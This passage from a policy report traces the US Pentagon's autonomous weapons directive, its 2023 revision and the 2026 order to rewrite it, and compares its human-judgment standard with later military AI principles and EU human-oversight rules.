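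The organisation welcomed the new limit on the area of an attack. It objected most to how the Department had treated the word "control", which the United States had often opposed in Geneva. The 2012 directive contained several warnings about failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system" to unauthorised parties. The 2023 revision removed one of these warnings and changed others to refer to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The unnamed official who briefed campaigners said that the changes were for technical accuracy, and that people had kept asking how control differed from judgment.

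The edit left the substance mostly intact. A weapon that an enemy has hijacked still fails the standard, and "interfering" may cover more than hijacking. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets. The edit matters more for diplomacy. Campaigners could once point out that the Pentagon's own policy treated losing control as a danger, and it is now harder to quote the policy that way.

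Human Rights Watch's criticism of the new definition of "unintended engagement" was less persuasive. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to things operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 version covers force "against" them. The organisation feared that the directive would no longer address an attack that hit its target and also wrecked civilian infrastructure. But it did not quote the end of the definition, which in both versions includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. The new check on risks to non-targets also suggests that the directive still covers such attacks. The official said that the change was meant to broaden the term, and nothing in the text contradicts this.

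The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is harder to judge. The newer phrase appears six times, and Human Rights Watch correctly called it weaker. It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to fool it. The risk is that "sufficient", like "appropriate", lets the people applying the rule decide how much is enough. The 2023 text makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a firmer standard could follow.

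Human Rights Watch also complained that key terms stayed ambiguous. The definition of a specific target group addresses part of that complaint, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still undefined. The Department added to the glossary that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk to its lowest level by "never engaging targets". Campaigners who want to prohibit some weapons think never engaging is sometimes the right choice, and no rewording of the directive would have met that objection.

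"Relatively minor" is a fair description of the changes to the central rule and basic procedure, but it understates the importance of the exemptions. The Navy expects to operate many uncrewed vessels and can now arm them for self-defence without seeking approval from three senior officials, which is a change of policy, even if a sensible one.

### What Congress added

When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Congress had not yet passed a law requiring reports on it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive. The 2025 act added a yearly report on approvals and deployments, and the 2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

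Notice comes after a change is made, so a new version could be in force for a month before the defence committees hear of it. Their members could then hold hearings or write a different rule into the next act.

The directive does not require the Department to tell anyone outside it what the senior officials have approved, and the annual report fills that gap. But the report covers only what the Pentagon classifies as lethal autonomous weapons, so a missile that its programme has labelled semi-autonomous may never appear in it. To check the label, committee staff would need the written record that the 2023 text calls for, and the summaries of the acts mention no right to see it.

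Notifying Congress of waivers became more important after the 2023 text made waivers easier to request. Otherwise, the Deputy Secretary could waive senior review of a weapon and Congress might not know. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of the three acts requires the Pentagon to tell the public, and Pentagon spokespeople had already refused to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop.

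### The order of June 2026

NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, and one paragraph of it deals with updating the directive. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy and support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. After the update, the White House wants yearly reviews to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

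Parts of that policy could conflict. One tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI. Another requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. The memorandum does not rank these requirements. An update could trim the senior review to satisfy the first or keep the review and add tests to satisfy the second, so the order alone does not show which the Pentagon would choose.

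The memorandum also does not mention human judgment. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears only in an accusation that competitors neglect it. The passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not cover the use of force. The closest the memorandum comes to requiring human judgment is its instruction to respect the chain of command, which a weapon that chose its own targets could satisfy if a properly authorised commander had switched it on.

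The word "controllable" returns in the White House memorandum, three years after the directive's editors took out uses of "control". The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary. That sounds like supervising an autonomous weapon, but elsewhere the memorandum often addresses the risk that a company might disable or alter a system that troops depend on.

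### The case for speed

The White House argued that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept building and using autonomous weapons. It also claimed that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gave the pace of progress in AI as the reason for yearly reviews.

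Some evidence supports the point about competitors. Just Security cites a Ukrainian intelligence report that Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. If American forces faced large numbers of such weapons, a policy under which approving a response took years would be a serious problem.

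It is much less clear that the directive has caused delay. The Pentagon had not required a review for any weapon by 2019, so the review cannot have delayed many by then, though it may have discouraged programmes from proposing weapons that would need one. An urgent waiver is also already available when a commander cannot wait. Only people inside the Department would know whether the review is slow in practice, and they have not published figures.

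The argument for reviewing the text every year is stronger. In the ten years between the first version and the second, machine learning changed what a cheap drone could recognise. Just Security's article, written during the 90 days, called for clearer definitions and opposed a wholesale overhaul. Besides the limits of a target group, it discussed what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. In such a network, most of the autonomy may be outside the weapon. The directive covers weapon systems, and in 2023 the Department expressly excluded systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends a target, gets a person's approval and then passes the target to an ordinary missile could therefore fall outside the directive.

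Because weapons take years to develop, annual changes could also subject a programme to different rules between its approval for formal development and its fielding. The Department could avoid this by reviewing the text each year and changing it only when necessary, which the memorandum allows.

### Gallego's objections

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in the letter, but argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or the deaths of civilians in allied countries, and that an allied government might respond by restricting American bases or flights over its territory. Knowing this, an enemy could try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

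This argument is stronger than the general complaint about safety because it appeals to military advantage, the White House's own standard. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns show that automated defences can kill allied airmen even without enemy interference. The risk of deliberate manipulation on foreign soil is more speculative, and Gallego asked whether the Department had assessed it. The directive already requires testers to consider adversaries who adapt, but an accelerated process might not leave them time to do so.

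Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. They include how often allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is developing such weapons, has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. Some of the questions go beyond the directive. Gallego asked about friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems, and a system that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon.

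Criticism of the 90-day deadline is reasonable, since the working group that wrote the 2012 text took about 18 months. Updating is easier than starting afresh, and the Pentagon could meet the order by correcting a few definitions. But removing a safeguard responsibly would require finding out what it had prevented. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Department had disclosed little about how it applied the directive, so outsiders cannot judge what harm a change would do.

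In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Gallego asked for a "constructive and deliberative" approach. A Defense Department official replied that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. Neither published version of the directive requires a human operator in the loop, so Gallego could not tell from the reply what the update would keep.

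### Where the rewrite stands

In mid-August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09. No later version appears to have become public by early December.

The Department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum does not order publication and provides for a classified annex, although the Department cleared all the earlier versions for public release. If an unpublished update exists, the 2024 law still requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest public statement of the rules and the one to use in judging a weapon.

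The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with organising forces for autonomous war. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo dated 30 November set deadlines for the new command, two months after Hegseth proposed it. The target is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

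## From weapons rule to general principles for military AI

The directive applies only to weapons, but between 2019 and 2024 American officials and their NATO allies wrote rules for military AI of every kind. Some of the wording seems to resemble the directive's, though not all of it necessarily came from there. Governments, companies and professional bodies published dozens of sets of AI principles in those years, and most included the idea that people should stay responsible for what machines do, so officials could easily have reached that view without the directive.

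### Telling influence from coincidence

From here on, this report counts shared wording, explicit citation, and people who worked on both texts as evidence that the directive influenced a later text, but it does not count similar ideas alone.

Shared wording suggests that one text influenced another only if the wording is distinctive. Two committees are unlikely to independently choose the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but any committee might use the word "oversight". A citation is better evidence because the writers name their source, although people also cite documents to justify a decision they have already made. Overlap in personnel is the weakest evidence, because someone who worked on both texts could have carried an idea from one to the other but may not have.

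The Cove reports that the British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024, uses a standard of "appropriate human oversight". That is close in spirit to the directive, and British and American forces work together constantly, but the two phrases share only the ordinary words "appropriate" and "human". Without a citation or a shared drafter, the resemblance is not enough to show that the directive influenced Britain's rules.

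### Scharre at CNAS

Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to his contributor biography on Just Security, *Paul Scharre*. In his last year there, he was special assistant to the under secretary for policy and helped lead a group on the rules for transferring uncrewed aircraft. He then joined CNAS, a think tank. When CNAS (2021) announced his promotion to vice president, he had worked there for seven years and had run its technology programme for four.

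CNAS started a project called Ethical Autonomy with support from the MacArthur Foundation, a private charity. The project's stated purpose was to help states, activists, academics and militaries with the questions that autonomous weapons raise, and its first publication was a 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz. Scharre and Horowitz argued that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate things: how closely a person supervises a machine, how complex the machine is, and which decision it makes. Once someone has set them, a mine and a toaster both run without a person in the loop, and both use simple switches, but only the mine is dangerous. They therefore wrote that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task.

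They also concluded that, because autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, any definition in the treaty debate that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. They criticised campaigners for not making clear what they wanted to ban. The paper left the legal and moral questions for later, but a definition settles some of them in advance, because a treaty cannot restrict homing missiles if its definition excludes them. They defended the same boundary that the directive used, and Scharre had helped to draw it.

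Scharre's audience grew. His current CNAS staff page, *Paul Scharre*, lists testimony to both Armed Services Committees of Congress and talks at the United Nations, NATO, the Pentagon and the CIA. His first book, "Army of None", about autonomous weapons, won the Colby Award in 2019, and Bill Gates named it one of the five best books of 2018. His second, "Four Battlegrounds", is about AI and national power. Several of the bodies that heard him later wrote their own principles or oversaw the people who did, so he had an opportunity to influence them, though a list of speaking engagements can't show whether he did.

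### Horowitz in and out of government

Horowitz came to the subject from political science. He joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2007, and his first book argued that whether armed forces adopt a new technology or fall behind depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires.

His later papers, listed in his curriculum vitae (University of Pennsylvania, *Michael Horowitz*, 2024), cover public opinion on killer robots, the effect of autonomous weapons on deterrence, and confidence-building measures for military AI. These are voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that rivals can take to make an accidental war less likely. He wrote about these measures with Scharre for CNAS in January 2021, and several times with Lauren Kahn, a former student.

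In April 2022 Horowitz moved to the Pentagon. *Rules of Engagement* (Krueger, 2025), a profile in the university's alumni magazine, reports that Colin Kahl, then the under secretary for policy, hired him to run the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Kahl had first met Horowitz, then 15, while teaching at a debate camp. Kahl also recalled that Horowitz had helped to draft one of the Department's first directives on autonomous weapons during a fellowship in 2013. But Carter had already signed the 2012 directive by then, and the next version, in 2017, made only clerical changes. Either the year is wrong or Kahl was thinking of another document, so his recollection is poor evidence that Horowitz helped to write the original.

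While leading the 2023 revision, Horowitz was also trying to get more autonomous systems into service. He worked on Replicator, a programme to give American troops large numbers of cheap drones by August 2025. He told Krueger that his biggest concern on entering government was that it was "resting on its laurels" while China caught up. Kahl described the policy work as a guide to how the military could innovate and "maximize speed". Both seem to have thought rules and speed were compatible, and Ochmanek had defended the 2012 directive in much the same way.

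Horowitz went back to Pennsylvania in August 2024. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to *Dr. Michael C. Horowitz* (2026), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. *Michael Horowitz*, from the consulting firm WestExec, lists him as a senior adviser to the firm, and Doha Forum's *Prof. Michael C. Horowitz* lists him as a member of a global commission on the responsible use of military AI.

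### The traffic between the Pentagon and think tanks

Careers like these invite the complaint that officials write a rule, leave to explain and defend it from outside, and then return to revise it, so the people best placed to judge the rule also have the most invested in it. When Gubrud disputed the directive's definitions in 2014 and 2015, he was arguing with the man who had led its drafting and the man who would lead its revision. He had no comparable way to get his own test into the directive.

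Money is another concern, though the public record contains nothing very damning. MacArthur is a private foundation and does not sell weapons. Horowitz's CV lists current grants from the Carnegie Corporation, for work on making research relevant to policy, and from the Air Force's research office, for a study of bias and decision-making in space. The Air Force grant does not show that he shaped his conclusions to please the Air Force. Consulting is harder to assess because a biography that names the firm does not name its clients.

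The movement of people in and out of the Pentagon can be defended. Few people understand both how missiles work and how the Pentagon approves them, and Scharre and Horowitz published their arguments where anyone could challenge them, which would have been harder to do with officials who had stayed inside.

If the same dozen or so experts take part whenever Washington discusses military AI, nearly any two documents will have somebody in common. Such overlap is therefore weaker evidence of influence here than in a larger field, and the case for influence also needs shared wording or citations.

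### The Defense Innovation Board's proposal

In 2018 the Pentagon's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, to propose ethical principles for AI. Over 15 months, the Board held round tables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft. The Board issued its proposal on 31 October 2019 (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). Klare took part in one of the Board's sessions, so his account is partly an insider's.

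The Defense Innovation Board needed a new text because the directive does not deal with AI as such, or with AI outside weapons. The Board pointed this out in *AI Principles*, the short version of its proposal, where it also distinguished AI from autonomy. It proposed five principles for both combat and non-combat systems: the Department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first of these, people should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and stay answerable for how the Department builds, deploys and uses AI, and for the outcomes.

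This passes all three parts of the test. The wording is the directive's, minus the word "human" and the reference to force. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, a much longer paper, quotes the directive's central sentence, describes it as a precedent and recommends it as "a standard to continue using". Kahl attended a session, and Horowitz and Robert Work, the former Deputy Secretary, who was by then at CNAS, gave interviews. Scharre is not among those named, but several participants asked the Board to withhold their names.

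The supporting document also shows how the Board extended the standard from weapons to other uses of AI. The Board quoted a 2016 statement by the American delegation in Geneva that the appropriate level of judgment depends on factors such as the mission and how close civilians are. It then argued that uses of AI in personnel, health care and logistics vary "in a similar manner". The vagueness of "appropriate", which campaigners disliked, made the phrase easy to apply outside weapons. But the delegation had tied it to battlefield factors, most of which do not apply to work such as payroll, and the Board did not list others to replace them.

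The Board was more specific about judgment in armed conflict than the directive is. It compared a responsible commander to a person giving consent, who must act voluntarily, intentionally and with the relevant information. On this view, a commander who does not know how a system behaves has not exercised judgment by switching it on. The Board also thought that people need "off-ramps", meaning time and options to back away from a fight, and that two opposing AI systems might react to each other too fast to allow this. It suggested borrowing from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices hit a set limit, and mentioned caps on the force a system may use and extra layers of authorisation. The principle itself includes none of this detail.

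The proposal also drew on sources other than the directive. Heather Roff, an outside expert, wrote it with members of the Board. In 2016 she and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 had written a briefing paper on meaningful human control. The Board cited the paper for its idea that responsibility comes in layers, with designers, testers and buyers in one, commanders and operators in another, and courts-martial and state liability after the fighting in a third. The Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed that May. The people it consulted included a campaigner from Stop Killer Robots, the sociologist Lucy Suchman, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic.

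The Board also mentioned an older influence, the Department's Law of War Manual. The manual's discussion of autonomous functions, published in 2015, reflects legal work that officials did in 2012 in connection with the directive. Under the manual, someone who uses a weapon that picks its own targets may have to take extra precautions, such as monitoring it or adding a shutoff timer.

### What the Department kept and what it cut

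The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described them as "just about identical" to the Board's. The headings are the same, but most of the edits change the principles in the same direction.

The Board had wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The Department dropped "outcomes". It also changed "avoid unintended bias" to "minimize unintended bias". Where the Board had wanted a way to switch off systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", the Department removed "escalatory", the last trace of the off-ramps. Together, these edits make the text easier to comply with, though each has an innocent explanation. Nobody can avoid all bias, for example, and a commander cannot answer for every result in a war.

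The Department also added the word "care", so that its personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The directive already used "appropriate care" in a separate sentence about the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons. The new principle may have combined the two phrases, but "care" is such a common word that the match is only weak evidence of this.

In 2021 CNAS proposed seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat, intended to "complement and build on" the directive and the AI principles. It argued mainly that better AI could reduce mistakes. According to an analysis it cited, misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors. It also pointed to the American cruiser Vincennes, whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner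 in 1988, killing 290 people. These are good reasons to want better sensors and software, but they offer little help in deciding how much judgment to leave to the crew once it has them.

The five principles in turn influenced the directive in 2023, when Horowitz's revision added them to it. Scharre said that until then it had been unclear how the two policies related.

### NATO, the Political Declaration and the 2024 memorandum

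NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The Cove quotes the relevant principle as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". The first half matches the 2020 American principle word for word, which is strong evidence of borrowing. NATO almost certainly took the phrase from the 2020 principles rather than from the directive itself, since it includes "care" and leaves out the use of force. The phrase still descends from the directive, by way of the American principles.

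Horowitz is the connection between the directive and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced in The Hague in February 2023, a few weeks after the revised directive took effect. According to Krueger, he wrote the declaration. He told her that one of its sources was an article he had written at Pennsylvania with a former undergraduate, probably one of his papers with Kahn on confidence-building measures. The declaration therefore grew partly out of academic work on avoiding accidental war, which is worth tracing as a source in its own right.

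Some 58 countries had joined the declaration by 27 November 2024, including Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That is respectable support for a non-binding text. The declaration also suited the American government, which was resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva, because it let states promise good conduct without accepting a ban.

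President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 came with a framework for governing AI in national security agencies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, describes its emphasis as protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Those concerns are mainly about what agencies do with information on people rather than who picks a target, so on that description the directive seems to have had little influence on the memorandum.

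| Text | Standard or aim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, 2012 and 2023 | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Defense Innovation Board's proposal, 2019 | Human beings exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible | Development, deployment, use and outcomes of all the Department's AI |
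| Department's AI Ethical Principles, 2020 | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | Development, deployment and use of all the Department's AI |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI in defence |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ethical, responsible and effective development and use | Military AI and autonomy in the countries that join |
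| National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 | Protection of rights, civil liberties and privacy | AI in national security agencies |

### Judgment without a weapon

The directive's rule is an instruction to engineers about design, while the 2020 principle governs the conduct of anyone in the Department who develops or uses AI, whether or not the software could hurt anyone.

One of the Board's examples was software that helps choose whom to promote. A program trained on past promotions may learn the prejudices of past promotion boards. The Board also cited Idaho, where a judge ruled in 2016 that an automated formula for allocating disability benefits had treated people arbitrarily. The directive applies to neither case. The 2020 principle sensibly requires an officer who relies on a promotion program to exercise appropriate judgment and care, but it doesn't specify which questions the officer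 must answer, as the law of war does for a commander in an attack.

The wider scope of the AI principles matters more for software that recommends targets, which may fall outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon. The principles cover such software and are probably the closest thing in the Department's general policy to a rule on human judgment in its use.

But the directive's procedure, with its three senior officials, two checklists and extra approval before fielding, still applied only to weapons. The Board had recommended a senior steering committee and a ranking of AI uses by risk, so it recognized that principles need procedures to support them. Developers of targeting software have to follow the same principles as developers of autonomous missiles, but they do not have to convince an under secretary that they have done so.

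### What still stands in late 2026

In June 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, which rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance", presumably including the framework. The order also required officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies.

NATO's principles remain in place, and The Cove listed them in 2026 among the standards Australia's partners work to. NSPM-11 does not mention the Political Declaration, so it neither withdrew American support nor renewed it. Sasha Baker, Horowitz's former direct superior at the Pentagon, predicted in 2025 that the Trump administration would want to keep much of what Horowitz's team had put in place. So far, that has been true of the directive, whose 2023 text is still the latest public version.

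It is unclear whether the Department has formally withdrawn its own 2020 AI principles. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy to speed up adoption. Defense One (2026) reported that the "blockers" the strategy set out to remove included "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, and quoted a section heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The heading also refers to "clarifying" responsible AI, which is not the same as abolishing it.

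NSPM-11 puts further pressure on the five principles because it requires the Department to bring all its relevant policies into line with the new order. The principles that AI be reliable and governable would easily meet that requirement. The order also calls for reliable AI, and its requirement that systems be steerable and controllable is close to what the Department meant by governable. The order has no counterpart to the principle on judgment and care.

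The principles still have firm authority over weapons because a paragraph in the 2023 directive restates them. Their first sentence came from the 2012 version, and the directive is now their clearest remaining source of authority. If the rewrite that Trump ordered drops that paragraph, the principles could lapse for weapons without any announcement.

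## Human oversight in civilian AI rules

Civilian AI rules usually call for "human oversight", a phrase the directive does not use. Still, some of their clauses closely resemble the directive's, particularly those on displays, training and switching a system off. In Europe, most of the resemblance has causes other than the directive, because European law limited automated decisions long before the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons. The American rules contain wording that almost certainly came from the Pentagon, but it covers shutting systems down and leaves out the directive's idea of judgment.

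### Limits on decisions by computer

In January 1978 France passed a law on computers and personal files, after a public outcry over a government plan to link its records on citizens. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile when assessing behaviour, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

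The EU's 1995 data protection directive spread the second part of this rule to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it rested solely on automated processing of things like their creditworthiness or their performance at work. The European Commission gave a fair description of automation bias when it proposed the clause in 1992, 20 years before the Pentagon's directive. It explained that a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

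The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 law in 2016 and kept the right in Article 22. When an exception allows a fully automated decision, the person affected can usually obtain "human intervention", put their case and contest the result. The Commission's first draft of the regulation, from January 2012, already mentioned human intervention. Ashton Carter signed the Pentagon directive ten months later, so the GDPR's rule cannot have come from it.

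It is a little less clear whether one later text drew on the weapons debate. Guidance that European data protection regulators finalised in February 2018 said that a person's involvement must be "meaningful" and not "just a token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. By then campaigners had been calling for "meaningful human control" of weapons for about five years. But the regulators did not cite that debate, and "meaningful" is an ordinary word that they could have chosen independently.

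Unlike the directive, the data protection rules give a right to the person affected by a decision, and that right mostly takes effect afterward. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant can ask for a person to review the case, and the bank can reverse the refusal. Review after a missile strike cannot undo the harm, which is a good reason for a weapons policy to concentrate on design and approval beforehand.

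### Research on supervising machines

Engineers and psychologists had meanwhile been studying how people supervise machines in cockpits, factories and control rooms. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-point scale of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the fifth level the computer picks an action and carries it out if a person approves. At the sixth it also picks the action, but tells the person in time to stop it. These levels roughly match what people now call "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

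The US Office of Naval Research paid for that report, so this part of the history is linked to the Pentagon, though not to the directive. The rest came largely from civilian industry and aviation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating an industrial process leaves the operator with the jobs people do worst, such as watching for rare faults and taking over suddenly in an emergency. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, in work on how pilots and others use computerised aids.

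This research makes it harder to trace influence from one oversight rule to another, because anyone who consults it will write much the same requirements: readable displays, operators who know the machine's limits, and some way to take over. Noel Sharkey adapted the scale for the campaign against autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's drafters included people from its research and testing offices. If a civilian rule and the directive both require a clear display, both requirements may come from the same engineering textbooks.

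### The weapons debate reaches Brussels

The debate about autonomous weapons reached the people who wrote Europe's AI principles mainly through campaigners and philosophers. The clearest evidence is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group's rapporteur, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had just co-written a paper on meaningful human control. The statement traces that principle to proposals for constraining future weapons and also applies it to driverless cars, arguing that someone has to be morally responsible for what the machine does. Its source for the principle is the campaign group Article 36, and it never mentions the American directive.

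The advisers thought the transfer from weapons to civilian machines was easy because the software is much the same. They wrote, less carefully, that a majority of the weapons convention's members had endorsed meaningful human control, although the Geneva talks work by consensus and had adopted no such principle. They also objected to calling machines "autonomous", as the directive does with weapons, because they held that autonomy in the moral sense belongs only to people.

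The advisers asked whether people would end up as "moral 'crumple zones'", put beside a machine only to absorb the blame when it fails. The question applies to every rule in this section, because a law can require a human overseer without preventing that.

A second approach came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU law-making. On 31 May 2017 the EESC (2017) adopted an opinion on AI. Its rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, from the committee's workers' group. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the EESC's press release on the opinion, Muller called for a "human-in-command" approach, which she said meant more than technical control. She said people should decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which jobs and medical decisions to hand over to it. Warfare was one of the opinion's 11 areas of concern, but Muller's examples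 were about work, care and privacy.

Members of the European Parliament were following the weapons talks too. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* reports that in September 2018 they backed a ban by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. They defined the weapons as lacking human control over "critical functions such as target selection and engagement". This definition combines campaigners' language with a description of the weapons close to the directive's.

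### The expert group's 2019 guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, including Muller. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an account by the group's coordinator. A representative of the ethics advisers presented their statement at the first meeting, and it became the experts' first theoretical input. This is a documented link between the weapons campaign and the expert group.

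The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published a first draft of its ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018. One of its ten requirements was "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Under the draft, systems with more autonomy needed more testing and stricter governance, and people using AI systems at work had to be free to depart from the systems' recommendations. A checklist for developers included whether they had planned a "stop button". The section on oversight did not use the "loop" terms from the weapons debate, and the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared only in a separate passage on lethal autonomous weapons.

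More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, cut the list to seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". According to the European Commission's summary, organisations can achieve oversight through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. The final guidelines also dropped the words "meaningful human control" from the passage on weapons.

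Human-in-command is the easiest of these to trace, since the expert group borrowed it from the EESC. The guidelines define it as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". This repeats Muller's phrase and idea, and Muller sat on the group.

Engineers had long used "in the loop" for simulations with a person at the controls when the US Air Force wrote, in a 2009 plan for drones, that people would increasingly be "on the loop". "Losing Humanity", the 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard, made both terms standard in the weapons debate. The directive does not use either term, so their appearance in civilian AI rules is not evidence of its influence.

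The expert group also widened "on the loop" to include intervention during the design cycle as well as monitoring of the system in operation. It added that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, which is roughly the American position in Geneva. There is no sign that the group took this view from the Americans, and it could have reached the same view by considering civilian systems such as spam filters. None of its 52 members is publicly known to have worked on the directive. It is therefore unclear whether the group's loop terms came from the weapons debate, and the evidence does not point to the Pentagon as their source.

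### From the guidelines to Article 14

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned the guidelines' first requirement into law. Article 14, its main provision on the subject, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a medical device. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it said it had derived the requirements for these systems from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final Act's preamble also mentions the guidelines.

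*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online version, requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override its output. Both the phrase and the idea come from the guidelines' definition of human-in-command, and ultimately from the EESC's opinion about jobs and care.

The 'stop' button in the same article appeared in the experts' 2018 draft. The idea is probably older, because European law had required emergency stop devices on factory machines since 1989 and the AI Act follows the same model of product safety law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a report on military and civilian AI in which Parliament called for people to be able to "correct or disable" any AI that behaved unexpectedly. Parliament adopted the report by 364 votes to 274 in January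 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal. Some of the same politicians were therefore thinking about both subjects, but the experts' draft had already included a stop button.

Article 14 thus comes mostly from European civilian sources. The campaign against autonomous weapons was part of the background, through the ethics advisers. None of the texts leading to Article 14 mentions the directive, which influenced them at most indirectly, as one of the policies that campaigners were arguing against.

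### Article 14 beside the directive

Even without a link between them, the two rules are worth comparing, because they answer many of the same questions.

| Subject | The directive | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Trained operators must find the display readily understandable and be able to follow the weapon's status | Designers must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" |
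| Stopping | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; an attack that exceeds its intended limits must end or seek more input from an operator | Overseers can override or reverse an output, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" |
| Trained people | The services train and certify operators, who must understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations | Overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations"; Article 26 requires users to choose people with competence, training and authority |
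| Automation bias | Not named | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it |
| Approval of the system before use | Senior officials approve novel weapons before development and again before fielding | Nothing in this article; other articles require an assessment, which the provider often carries out itself |
| Approval of each decision | Not required | Two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with exceptions |

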